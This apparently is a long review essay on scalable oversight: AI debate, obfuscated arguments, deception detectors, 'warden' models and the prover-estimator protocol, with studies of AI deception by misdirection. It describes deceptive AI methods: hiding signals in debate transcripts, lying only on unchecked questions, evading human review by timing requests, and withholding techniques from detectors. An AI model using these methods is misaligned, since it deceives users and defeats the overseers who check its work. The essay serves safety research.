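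Elsewhere, Soares imagines an AI whose training blocks any thought about evading human review. The AI notices unexplained delays when it sends long instructions to a laboratory, not knowing that human review causes them. It treats the delays as an abstract puzzle, as it has done with many other problems, and finds that they shrink if it sends a dozen short requests first and waits for a certain weekday. None of these steps looks deceptive on its own. Soares calls the story implausibly specific, and it is not evidence that real systems will behave this way.

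A helper is an attempt to ensure that deception no longer gives an AI an advantage. Soares considers this as hard as solving alignment. He may be right that removing every advantage is that hard, but the debate safety case requires less, since it tolerates a few errors.

### When the judge can't follow the details

Judges who get lost in an argument fall back on general principles, such as trusting established experts or distrusting whoever stands to gain, but both debaters can appeal to such principles.

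Two episodes in cryptography show how little such principles can settle. The US National Security Agency helped shape the tables at the core of DES, a cipher that became a US standard in 1977, and outsiders suspected sabotage. Around 1990, researchers published a new method of attack and found that the tables were unusually good at resisting it. The agency also promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that became a standard in 2006. Outsiders again suspected sabotage, this time probably correctly, but the generator stayed in use for years, until leaked documents in 2013 made the suspicion hard to dismiss. The same principles applied in both cases. One side could say that the agency employed some of the world's best cryptographers, and the other could say that it had a motive to weaken other people's codes, but only one of the designs was sound.

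The problem is worse when the truth conflicts with what the judge already believes. Suppose both debaters know that current physics is badly wrong on some point. Bob has to argue against textbooks that Alice can quote. Optimists reply that Bob can keep pointing out observations that the old theory gets wrong, without having to teach the judge a whole new theory. At each stage, the judge only has to find his claim more plausible than Alice's. That seems right to a point, but it assumes a patient judge. If the judge stops early, or counts agreement with the textbooks as strong evidence, Alice wins, and training will reward her for it.

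### Telling which adviser is honest

Yudkowsky has proposed a test in which a weak chess player takes advice from stronger players, some of whom are lying. The worry behind it is that a judge who could tell which adviser is honest would hardly need the advice. This is true in the simplest case, where one adviser says yes, another says no, and exactly one of them is honest. Picking the honest adviser is then the same as answering the question, and the two recommendations alone give the judge no information about which is right.

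The advisers have to add something that the judge can check. In the prime-counting game, no judge could count the primes among 10³⁰ numbers, but anyone can see that 15 is 3 × 5. The objection fails wherever a dispute can be settled by checking a fact like this, and mathematicians have proved that this is possible for some well-defined problems. The evidence is weaker for ordinary questions. In Sudhir and colleagues' demonstration, debate helped a weak AI judge only a little, on school maths that it could mostly do alone.

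A judge might instead rely on reputation, asking the advisers questions with known answers and trusting whoever does well. But a deceptive adviser who can guess which questions are tests will answer those honestly and lie only on the others. The judge would be assuming that advisers are as honest on unchecked questions as on checked ones, when a deceiver has a strong incentive not to be.

### Questions without feedback

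Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI and philosophy, objects that on some questions nobody can check which arguments are misleading. An engineer who miscalculates a load may discover the error when the bridge cracks, but if an AI gives people a persuasive but misleading argument about what they ought to value, later events may never reveal the mistake.

This objection is more serious than the others because it also undermines the means of testing a helper. Testers can't plant false answers, and developers can't train a helper, without knowing which answers are false. On a philosophical question, developers would have to use their own opinions as the answer key, and the helper would learn to defend those opinions. Yudkowsky's essay contest has the same problem, although the foundation could have waited until 2050 to see whether it was right.

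Some philosophical claims can be checked. In 1963 Edmund Gettier gave counterexamples, in about three pages, to the view that knowledge is justified true belief, and most philosophers accepted them. A helper could also look for counterexamples and contradictions. But philosophers still haven't agreed on a replacement definition, so even a decisive refutation may leave a judge with several answers and no way to choose among them, and a deceiver can argue for one that nobody has refuted.

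A helper trained on questions with known answers might also work on questions without them, as optimists hope, but nobody can test that assumption directly because a test would need the missing answers. Starting with checkable research, along the lines of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, only postpones the objection unless the results make philosophical arguments easier to trust.

### Misleading with true statements

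So far Alice has been arguing for something false, but she can also deceive without stating a falsehood. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) uses a definition of deception with three conditions: the deceiver intentionally influences someone's decision, that person believes something false, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. Alice can meet all three through careful omission or emphasis.

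In a reported experiment with a text-based role-playing game, 95.8% of an AI agent's successful deception was misdirection, meaning true statements and strategic framing, and very little was fabrication. The agent played a character that gave advice to players, which were also AI agents and had 36 different profiles. The experiment built on *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), a study in which each player was a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, prompted with the moral outlook of a *Dungeons & Dragons* character and a motivation such as wealth, safety or wanderlust.

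The deception took three steps. One program watched a player and inferred its profile, getting the motivation right 98–100% of the time but the belief system only 49%. A second inverted the profile, so that it misdescribed what the player wanted. A third wrote advice that suited the inverted profile. A player who wanted to explore might therefore get good advice on staying safe.

This design probably accounts for much of the 95.8%, because the program that wrote the advice could mislead the player just by giving sensible help to the wrong kind of person. The deception also had a modest effect, shifting players' behaviour by 7.3 percentage points overall and by 15.1 points among those motivated by wanderlust. No humans took part, and Starace and colleagues say the agent would need substantial re-engineering to work outside its game. They conclude that fact-checking would miss nearly all of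 this deception. If the statements are true, that conclusion holds whatever the size of the effect.

Other AI agents tell more outright lies. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tested whether one agent could deceive another into approving a request, and reports false claims in 75–81% of the transcripts, not counting inventions that nobody could verify. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), language models played a party game of hidden roles. GPT-4.1 never fabricated anything, while fabrication made up about 62% of DeepSeek-V3.1's deception in one role. The 95.8% is clearly not a general rate. But the current mix of deceptions matters less than how training would change it. If a helper reliably exposes false statements, the deceptions that survive will be built from true ones.

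Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, found that selections of true information could lead AI models from 14 families to false conclusions, with success rates of up to 74.4%. Models specialised for reasoning were more susceptible. Optimists reply that these models had no opponent, whereas in a debate Bob would supply the missing context. The experiment didn't test whether judges would then give that context its proper weight.

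Leaving things out isn't always deceptive, so a helper can't flag every omission. In one example from *Trilemma* (2026), a model gave true reasons for a choice of assignment but withheld a private one. In its written reasoning, the model described this as "selecting true facts" rather than fabricating them. People would often call that tact. A helper has to work out whether the omission leaves the judge with a false belief that matters, which requires knowing what the judge will infer.

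Follow-up questions may help expose an AI that misleads by omission. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers questioning an AI after it has answered and flagging any reply the AI knows to be false. The AI would then have to reveal what it left out or lie. But the questioner has to guess what is missing and establish what the AI believes, and the paper warns that this runs into many of the same difficulties as detecting deception directly. The approach also depends on a reliable lie detector, which nobody has yet. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that existing classifiers often failed when a model was playing a character with false beliefs.

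### A correct verdict that still misleads

Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a bridge is unsafe. It is unsafe, and Alice could prove this in many ways. She wins with evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. Bob gains nothing by disputing the hint, because the bridge is unsafe either way. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses this example to show that a judge can reach the correct verdict and still be misled about something else. If the real cause was a design fault, the judge would be right to close the bridge but wrong to sack the maintenance crew.

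In their model, Alice has a task objective Φ, such as winning the debate, and a hidden objective Ψ. She chooses the strategy that maximises the expected value of

Φ + λΨ,

where λ is how much she cares about the hidden objective. She considers only strategies that keep her expected task score above some acceptable level. Whenever several strategies would win, she can pick among them for reasons that the judge never examines.

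Holland and colleagues work this out for a 2024 version of debate that handles computations with random steps. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. The debaters then generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and this number determines the bit. Bob can challenge any probability he thinks is wrong, and the judge settles the dispute by sampling that step many times.

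Even an honest Alice has to estimate these probabilities, so the judge must allow for small errors. A dishonest Alice can hide a message in that allowance. To signal one hypothesis, she reports every probability too high by a small amount Δ, and to signal the opposite hypothesis, she reports them slightly too low.

She gets away with it if Δ is less than 1/(16d). Here d is at least 150, and it is larger when small errors in single steps have more effect on the final result. Against an honest Bob, her chance of winning then stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation really does output "yes". With a much larger Δ, Bob catches her and she usually loses. Meanwhile the information that the transcript carries about the hidden hypothesis grows at least in proportion to

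min(1, Δ²T),

where T is the number of steps. A tiny bias can therefore add up to a clear signal over a long debate.

The debate does have to be very long. Even with d at its minimum, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. This figure is rough because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified. The theorem also concerns how much the transcript reveals, and a judge might never notice the signal or might read it correctly. The bridge example therefore goes further than the mathematics. Holland and colleagues did no experiments with models or people, so we don't know how far a winning argument would mislead a real judge. They proved that the rules which secure a correct verdict in this protocol don't control what else the judge learns.

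Their partial fix lets Bob challenge a run of W steps in which Alice's errors are biased in the same direction, as well as a single step. The judge then checks the average error. This catches a bias of 1/(d√W) or more, so runs longer than 256 steps expose some of the biases that were previously safe for Alice. With a true claim, an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, while a biased one wins at most once in 150 debates. However, the judge has to re-check every step in the run, which debate was meant to avoid. The fix also requires numbers to average, and Bob has none when Alice is choosing which true facts about a bridge to mention first.

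## The case that detection can be made easier by training for it

A third view is that defenders can give detection the advantage because they decide how deceivers and detectors practice. Optimists and pessimists argue about which side has the advantage by nature, while this view holds that neither side's advantage is fixed. Its main statement is the essay *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (2022), which proposes finding and fixing weaknesses in human judgment the way security teams attack their own software to find holes and then patch them.

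### Practising against a deceiver

The proposal gives AIs three jobs. A persuader tries to convince people of statements that developers know to be true or false. It earns reward when people believe it, so it will learn to manipulate them if that works better than honest argument. An analyser studies the conversations and describes the techniques the persuader used. A detector then learns to recognise those techniques in new text.

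The analyser has to describe each technique clearly enough that a person with time and some simple AI tools could tell whether a passage contains it. A technique can be obvious, like an appeal to emotion, or subtle, like using the word "important" in slightly different senses at two points in an argument. People might never notice that shift in meaning themselves, but they can check it once a detector points to the two sentences. The essay also considers detectors that learn patterns nobody can put into words. These might catch more, but people couldn't tell whether they still worked in a new setting.

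Next, the persuader and the detector compete in repeated rounds. In one version, the persuader holds 100 conversations with people who have the current detector's help. Developers search the transcripts for new techniques, retrain the detector on them and start again. The persuader now gets less reward for old tricks, so it has to look for new ones. The contest ends when the persuader stops finding new tricks.

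Developers release a version of the model that was never trained to manipulate, along with a detector trained on everything the persuader came up with. They never release the persuader itself, and they repeat the process for each new generation of models. This is supposed to give defenders an advantage even if Alice can rehearse her lies in private, as pessimists worry, because developers have already made a copy of her rehearse and have kept the transcripts. The detector falls behind only if the released model, in the course of ordinary work, develops a technique that its copy missed while training to manipulate.

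An easy version of the exercise would use facts about history or science and test them on paid online workers. It should turn up general tricks, but it might miss tricks that only work on, say, someone reviewing code. A harder version would use claims like those the released AI will make, such as why it wrote a program the way it did. It would also test the staff who oversee the AI, ideally without telling them. To get reliable answers, developers could investigate a random sample of claims that an AI critic has disputed and keep those they become sure about. This finds claims that are hard to judge, but it leaves out questions where nobody becomes sure because there is no feedback.

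### Persuasion that favours truth

The essay calls a persuasion technique symmetric if it works almost as well for a falsehood as for a truth, and asymmetric if it works much better for a truth. An appeal to emotion is roughly symmetric. Deductive reasoning is asymmetric, because a valid argument from true premises can't have a false conclusion.

If the contest goes well, it should push the persuader towards asymmetric techniques. The detector can learn to treat these as a sign of truth, which gives the persuader a reason to use them whenever it is arguing for something true. Symmetric techniques become a warning sign, so the persuader has a reason to drop them. When it is arguing for something false, the best it can do is imitate an asymmetric technique, for example by writing a proof with a hidden gap.

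The essay accepts that this still leaves a race between the persuader's skill at imitating good arguments and the detector's skill at spotting imitations. The contest would remove flattery and emotional pressure, but a well-made obfuscated argument might still pass as a good one. The reasoning also assumes that the persuader optimizes only for its reward in the current conversation. A persuader that took later conversations into account might avoid good arguments even when telling the truth, to keep the detector from learning what they look like.

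A technique can be useful evidence even if honest AIs sometimes use it. In the essay's example, a detector tells the judge that a deceptive AI is three times as likely as a truthful one to use a certain technique in this kind of context. To see how much that is worth, imagine 1,000 answers, of which 10% are lies. Say the technique appears in 30% of the lies and 10% of the true answers. It then appears in 30 of the 100 lies and 90 of the 900 true answers. Of the 120 answers that contain it, 30 are lies, so seeing it raises the probability of a lie from 10% to 25%. In terms of odds,

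1/9 × 3 = 1/3.

Another technique with the same ratio would raise the probability to 50%, and a third would raise it to 75%, as long as the techniques occur independently. They may not, since an emotional writing style could produce several at once. The result also depends heavily on how common lies are. If only 1% of answers are lies, the first technique raises the probability to about 3%.

A judge who rejected every answer with the technique would throw out 90 true answers to catch 30 lies, and would miss the other 70 lies. A bigger problem is that the ratio only describes how deceivers behaved in the test, and an AI that learns which techniques attract attention will stop using them. The essay includes this prediction, along with the hope that such an AI will have to settle for less persuasive techniques or give up lying. That would help, but how much would depend on how persuasive the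 AI could still be with techniques the detector doesn't know.

### A helper that warns people privately

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of help a detector could give, without the training contest. The "warden" is an ordinary language model that reads a conversation between a person and another AI. After each of the AI's messages, the warden either stays silent or sends the person a short private note with reasons and one concrete suggestion. It can't see the other AI's private reasoning, and it can't block or change what the AI writes.

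The team recruited 120 people online, and each made four decisions while talking to an AI adviser. The adviser was a deceiver with a hidden goal in two of the decisions, chosen at random, and honest in the other two. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions, and the others had none. The deceiver was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Decision | The deceiver's hidden goal | Fall in its success with a warden |
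|---|---|---|
| Hire one of two candidates | Get the weaker candidate hired | 19 points |
| Set what files a website-building AI can use | Get access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points |
| Pick a business strategy to pitch to a board | Get the bold plan chosen, though it will probably pay less | 38 points |
| Invest in one of three funds | Sell a worse fund that earns the broker a high fee | 45 points |

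Overall, the deceiver succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The drop was statistically significant for every decision except hiring. Giving the deceiver a participant's personality scores and their answers to questions about computing and investing didn't significantly help it.

The warden also made people less willing to follow honest advice, which succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, it flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, when an honest adviser favoured the fund with the best expected return, the warden flagged the adviser's question as leading. The drop in success overstates the harm in the file task, because people who refused access usually offered to share just the files the AI needed.

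Whether this trade is worth making depends on how many advisers are deceivers. If *p* is the share that are, and a wrong decision costs the same whatever caused it, the warden helps on balance when

35.0*p* > 8.6(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is above about 20%. If 10% of advisers were deceivers, the warden would cause more bad decisions than it prevented. But if falling for a deceiver were ten times as costly as rejecting good advice, the threshold would drop to about 2.4%. An overseer who can ask an AI for another piece of work is closer to the second case than someone choosing an investment.

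Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations, with a language model in the person's place, to see how capable a warden has to be. They used 14 scenarios, including one in which an AI tries to talk its safety operator into giving it internet access. In each of seven model families, the most capable model was the deceiver and the least capable was the judge.

| Warden | Deceiver's success |
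|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As capable as the judge | 13.5% |
| In between | 12.8% |
| As capable as the deceiver | 10.8% |

Having any warden at all produced nearly all of the benefit. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, since the helper people can trust may well be weaker than the AI they are worried about. Telling the judge to be suspicious also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. In a separate comparison, the deceiver's success was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only send a fixed warning.

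The simulated judges followed the warden's advice far more closely than people did, and honest advisers lost 14.8 points rather than 8.6, so these figures are better evidence of how wardens differ than of how people would behave. The scenarios may also favour weak wardens. A small model can spot guilt, false urgency and mounting pressure because they are visible on the surface of a conversation, but a false step in a technical argument may look no different from a true one.

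The deceiver's 30.4% success rate was measured before either AI had any training against the other, and the deceiver's general instructions didn't mention a warden. Training could raise that rate by rewarding the deceiver for whatever got past the warden, or lower it by teaching the warden what it had missed.

### Do people heed warnings?

In another experiment, the only help that clearly worked was a warning that appeared at the moment of manipulation and didn't demand a reply. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at ten fixed points. At one point, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than another nearby. For some participants, a cartoon dog barked whenever a classifier detected manipulation, and a note asked them to think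 about it. These participants followed 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% for people with no help. When participants had to write a reply to the note before continuing, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the others.

The hardening proposal also suggests teaching overseers about manipulation in advance. In this experiment, a briefing on the five kinds of manipulation the chatbot used made no significant difference, although each group was small. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also review wider evidence, which is more favourable. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments, with about 37,000 people, found that showing people misinformation techniques in advance improved their judgment without making them distrust everything. But in five other studies, people who learned to spot emotional manipulation didn't get better at telling true from false unless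 they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

Participants in the Paris experiment could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. The barking dog made people comply less without making them flag more. People may therefore be able to resist manipulation that they can't identify. If so, a helper could still protect them, but any plan that relies on people to label examples would have trouble.

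The largest effect comes from a study whose warning labels were correct by design. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from an AI that was secretly pushing them towards a harmful belief. About half saw labels on its manipulative replies and could open an explanation of the tactic and the motive behind it. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's goal than those of people without the labels. Every participant talked to a manipulative AI, so the experiment couldn't measure how much labels would damage trust in an honest one.

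The interface took its labels from the manipulative AI itself, which had to choose a tactic before writing each reply. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two of the researchers agreed at only 0.35 to 0.49, and a language model agreed with them at 0.01 to 0.11. The 78% is therefore closer to the result expected with a perfect detector than with an available one. The low agreement between the two researchers is also a problem for the hardening proposal, which depends on people being able to check whether a technique is present.

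A detector can also use experiments instead of relying on the text. Suppose a coding AI gives an innocent reason for writing a program in an odd way, and a critic suspects that it wanted to create a security hole. Developers can restore a copy of the AI to the moment before it wrote the program and change the surrounding code so that the odd choice would no longer create a hole. If the innocent reason was the real one, the copy should make the same choice. They can also give another copy surrounding code in which the odd choice would still create a hole but the innocent reason no longer applies. If that copy makes the same choice, the AI was probably lying. The essay points out that an AI could survive many such tests only by following a consistent policy that it expects to create a few holes nobody will spot, which is much harder than taking an opportunity when it arises.

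### Accusations people don't believe

People have good reason to accept help, because they are poor at detecting lies on their own. In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* explains that people are better at recognising truths than lies because they call about 57% of messages true.

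These rates are even less useful when lies are rare. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* warns that a method with a high false-alarm rate can then produce many false accusations. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 100 lies, unaided judges would catch 47 lies and wrongly flag 351 true answers. An answer they flagged would have about a 12% chance of being a lie, up from 10% for any answer, compared with 25% for the single technique. Most of this research is about people judging other people, so the rates may differ for arguments written by AIs.

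Even so, people don't readily defer to a better detector. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether short accounts of events such as operations and car accidents were deceptive, as half of them were. Each account came with a verdict and a confidence level from a fictitious AI. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 89% for some participants and 54% for others.

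The more confidently the AI judged an account to be a lie, the further people moved away from its verdict. When the more accurate AI judged an account a lie, people moved its rating an average of 17 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale. When it judged an account truthful, they moved its rating only 3 points the other way. This may partly reflect people avoiding the ends of the scale, but their changes grew with the AI's confidence only when it judged an account a lie. The changes also made the verdicts worse. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the more accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, while people using it scored 0.76. People using the weaker AI did no better than it did alone.

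Participants who thought they were better lie detectors than the AI disagreed with it more, though this explained only part of the effect. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people assume honesty by default and know that a false accusation does harm. They describe an earlier study with a similar result, in which an algorithm identified lies with 69% accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

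The warden's warnings worked better, perhaps because they were about an AI rather than a person. They also included reasons, while Loconte and colleagues' AI gave only a score. If the reasons made the difference, a detector that can identify a deceptive answer but can't show why it is deceptive will lose much of its value when a person makes the final decision. Letting the detector decide alone would avoid this loss, but then nobody would catch its mistakes.

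### Objections to the hardening proposal

The most obvious danger is that the research will discover powerful ways to manipulate people, and that these will leak before any defence is ready. The essay's answer is to keep the persuader in a secure environment and release only models that have had no such training. Critics reply that the findings would also be valuable to advertisers, criminals and autocrats, and that a technique stays dangerous until everyone it works on has the defence. They compare the work to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Some of these techniques might appear anyway, since mass persuasion brings money and power, and in that case it is better for defenders to find them first. That is a reasonable argument for studying techniques near the current frontier, but a weak one for studying techniques that nobody else is close to finding.

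The detector may also miss techniques that never came up during training. Regular testing in many realistic settings helps, but a trick that depends on the details of a new programming language may not exist until someone uses that language. Some manipulation isn't visible in any single conversation. A chatbot that rarely says anything good about a certain group could turn millions of users against that group, even though each reply looks innocent. Developers could look for this bias by comparing large numbers of replies about different groups, as researchers already do when they test models for fairness.

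A misaligned persuader might also engage in exploration hacking by withholding its best techniques from the detector. According to the essay, this is especially risky with superhuman systems. The essay suggests rewarding the analyser for variety and training it on any technique it missed that people or other AIs found. These measures would help against an analyser that deliberately left techniques unreported, but not against a technique that the persuader never used.

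Finally, the detector's flags can be wrong. People can check a random sample of them, which will reveal common errors but not rare ones. The essay concedes that developers who investigate 100 cases in depth would probably miss an AI that deceives on 1,000 tasks in a million. The chance of finding none of those deceptions in a random sample of 100 tasks is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

The essay claims only a limited advantage for defenders. Its guess is that hardening might let people supervise AIs trained with 100 times more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) than they otherwise could. According to the essay, the method probably wouldn't work on AIs far more intelligent than any human, and the hope is that the AIs people can supervise will help them find a method that does.

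## Whether a false argument can be made too long to check

The three views first disagree on whether an honest debater can find the flaw in a sufficiently long false argument. A liar might choose an argument with a flaw that no one can find, perhaps not even the liar, and training a detector on examples won't help if such arguments look just like sound ones. Mathematical proofs and experiments with people are both relevant to this question.

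### Debates between people

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a small team tested debate in 2019 and 2020 with people in every role. An honest and a dishonest debater argued over a physics problem, such as one about icebergs or a ball on a string, and a judge who knew less physics picked the better answer. The first online workers the team hired as judges did poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The team then kept only people who got full marks on a short critical reasoning test but failed at least one easy physics question, so that the judges would be careful but still need the debate.

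Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop each one.

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Evading questions and steering away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims and objections, and one disputed claim becomes the topic of the next round |
| Making true claims that together give a false impression | The opponent can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
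| Switching between two meanings of a word | The opponent can cross-examine |
| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing the next topic costs points |
| Overstating how certain a claim is | Points depend on how accurate each side's probabilities are |

Nobody can copy a person for cross-examination, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the statement in question answered instead. Without the rule about probabilities, debaters trained only to win would learn to exaggerate. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, then 98% of the time a liar who puts it at 99.99% will look better than an honest debater who says 98%.

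None of these rules stops a dishonest debater who answers every question clearly but presents a long argument with a mistake that neither side can find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

### A recipe for hiding a mistake

They give a recipe for such arguments, which is easiest to follow in formal logic. Say Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, for example that some digit of π, far beyond any that anyone has computed, is even. She then makes two claims:

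- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together the two claims prove F, so at least one must be false. The first is false if the digit is odd, and the second is false if it is even. Bob knows that F is false, but he doesn't know the digit, so he can't tell which claim to attack, and neither could Alice. She now defends each claim in the same way, using a new unknown statement for each, which gives four claims of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds of doubling there are 1,024 claims, and each is equally likely to be the only false one.

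A judge would wonder why a debater had brought up a digit of π in a debate about icebergs, so in practice a dishonest debater picks subclaims that bear on the question and sound like something an honest debater would say. She wants each one to be probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After repeating this enough times, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to defend her answer easily.

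Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and Bob can't tell which. His best move is to challenge a step at random, and he will pick the false one in one debate out of 1,000. In the other 999, the judge finds nothing wrong with the challenged step and Alice wins. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, Bob and the judge would have to check 950 steps, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

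If the judge instead sees a sound argument of the same length, any step the judge examines will be correct, as it nearly always is in the false argument. A dishonest Bob can also claim that the sound argument contains a mistake he can't locate, which is exactly what an honest Bob would say about the false one.

If the judge accepts every argument that survives a challenge, Alice wins 100% of the time with the sound argument and 99.9% of the time with the false one. On Sudhir and colleagues' measure of whether truth pays, her score is

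log 1 − log 0.999 = 0.001.

Truth does pay, but so little that almost any other advantage would outweigh it, such as an answer the judge would rather hear.

### Why the judge can't just reject long arguments

The judge could instead reject every long argument that fails if any one step is wrong. This stops the liar, but it also rejects true answers supported by such arguments. Asking the AI to try again helps only if it can find a shorter argument for the same answer, and there may be none that the judge can follow.

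Barnes and Christiano think this is common. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer, but far less often can they write out an argument for it in a reasonable time that a layperson can check at every step. Their own reasoning is short because it uses sophisticated concepts, which they trust largely from experience. When Barnes and Christiano began to write out two honest physics arguments, they reached about 30 claims before half the argument was done. The largest disagreement on any claim at the end of a branch was between roughly 100% and 96%, so a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

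Rejecting arguments that are too long to check also favors one debater over the other. If the only good case for closing a factory is that long, a dishonest opponent who wants the factory to stay open can win by doing nothing.

A better judge might look for signs that an argument is obfuscated, which are sometimes present. RSA-2048 is a large number that fast tests show is not prime, although nobody has found its factors. Suppose Alice says it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one does, but he can't say which without solving a problem whose difficulty is the basis of a widely used encryption method. He can explain to the judge that finding the factors is extremely hard, while a mistake in the proof that the fast test works would be much easier to find. His failure to name the range is therefore only weak evidence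 that the number is prime, and Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate.

Their dishonest physics arguments had no such giveaway. Like the honest ones, they were long, and each depended on many claims all being right. They didn't follow the reasoning that had led anyone to the answer, but an honest argument may not either, because honest debaters have to replace their intuitions with steps that a judge can check. When a reader suggested debating whether an argument is suspicious, Barnes replied that an expert's reason for suspicion might be hard to defend in a debate, for instance that one way of approaching a problem feels messier than another.

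Barnes and Christiano thought they could write obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. This is strong evidence that the problem arises in ordinary language as well as in cryptography, but weaker evidence about how often liars would win, because *Debate update* reports examples but no win rates. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes said the team hadn't tested this systematically.

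The 2018 theorem assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters we can trust only answers to questions in a much smaller class called MA. These are roughly the questions whose answers have a complete proof short enough to write out and quick to check. A single adviser could supply such a proof, so in theory debate would lose most of its advantage over having one adviser.

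### Making the liar write out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed a version of debate in which both debaters have realistic computing power and the judge does far less work than either. One debater, Alice, has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The other, Bob, checks every step and points to one that is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step.

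This blocks the trick with π. Alice can't just assert that the digit is even, because she would have to write out the calculation, and she doesn't know how it ends. In the 1,000-step argument, Bob checks every step himself, which is easy for an AI if each step is simple enough for a person to judge. The theorem shows that, under suitable assumptions, a constant number of human judgments is enough to verify any polynomial-time computation that relies on such judgments. That number doesn't grow as the argument gets longer.

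The judge may need to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little for a computation made of *s* elementary logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation and Bob points to one. The judge reads Bob's message, the result Alice gave at that point and the two inputs to it, which comes to at most

log₂ *s* + 3

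bits. For a million operations, that is 23 bits. However, this result again assumes debaters with unlimited power, so it tells us how much work the judge saves and not whether a realistic Bob can find the mistake.

The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that the honest side has to produce and check the entire argument, instead of following just one path through the tree of arguments, as had been hoped. For a large program, the honest side would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Doubly-efficient debate also can't use what an AI knows from experience but can't spell out, and physics experts relied heavily on this kind of knowledge.

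### Paying for good estimates

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep the single path and stop requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each of them is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. The debate goes like this:

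1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small payment if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. A second random draw, using Bob's new probabilities, settles which subclaims count as true for now, and so whether the claim holds. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
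4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the two repeat the process on it. In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The possible payments grow each round, so that when an honest Alice catches Bob in a bad estimate, she gains more than she has lost to him so far.

Consider the false 1,000-step argument again, treated as a single round. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of zero, and Alice gets no opening payment. He then says that exactly one step is false but that he doesn't know which, so he gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. His estimates fit together, so Alice can't gain from an inconsistency. She picks a step and says his estimate is too low. If the step is true, she gains 0.001, and if it is false, she loses 0.999. On average she gets

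0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

She earns nothing from the obfuscated argument, even though Bob has no idea where the mistake is. To make money, she would need to know more than he does about where it is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can give estimates that she can't, on average, tell from the truth. But the computing power Bob needs rises exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so Alice has to split her argument a few pieces at a time. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it, and developers would have to hope that training finds him. The paper recommends giving Bob several training updates for each one Alice gets.

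### What the stability condition excludes

A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against a sound argument. He gives the true conclusion a probability of zero and each of the 1,000 true steps a probability of 99.9%. His estimate for each step is off by only 0.001, so Alice can gain very little by challenging one. The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest Alice only when her argument is stable.

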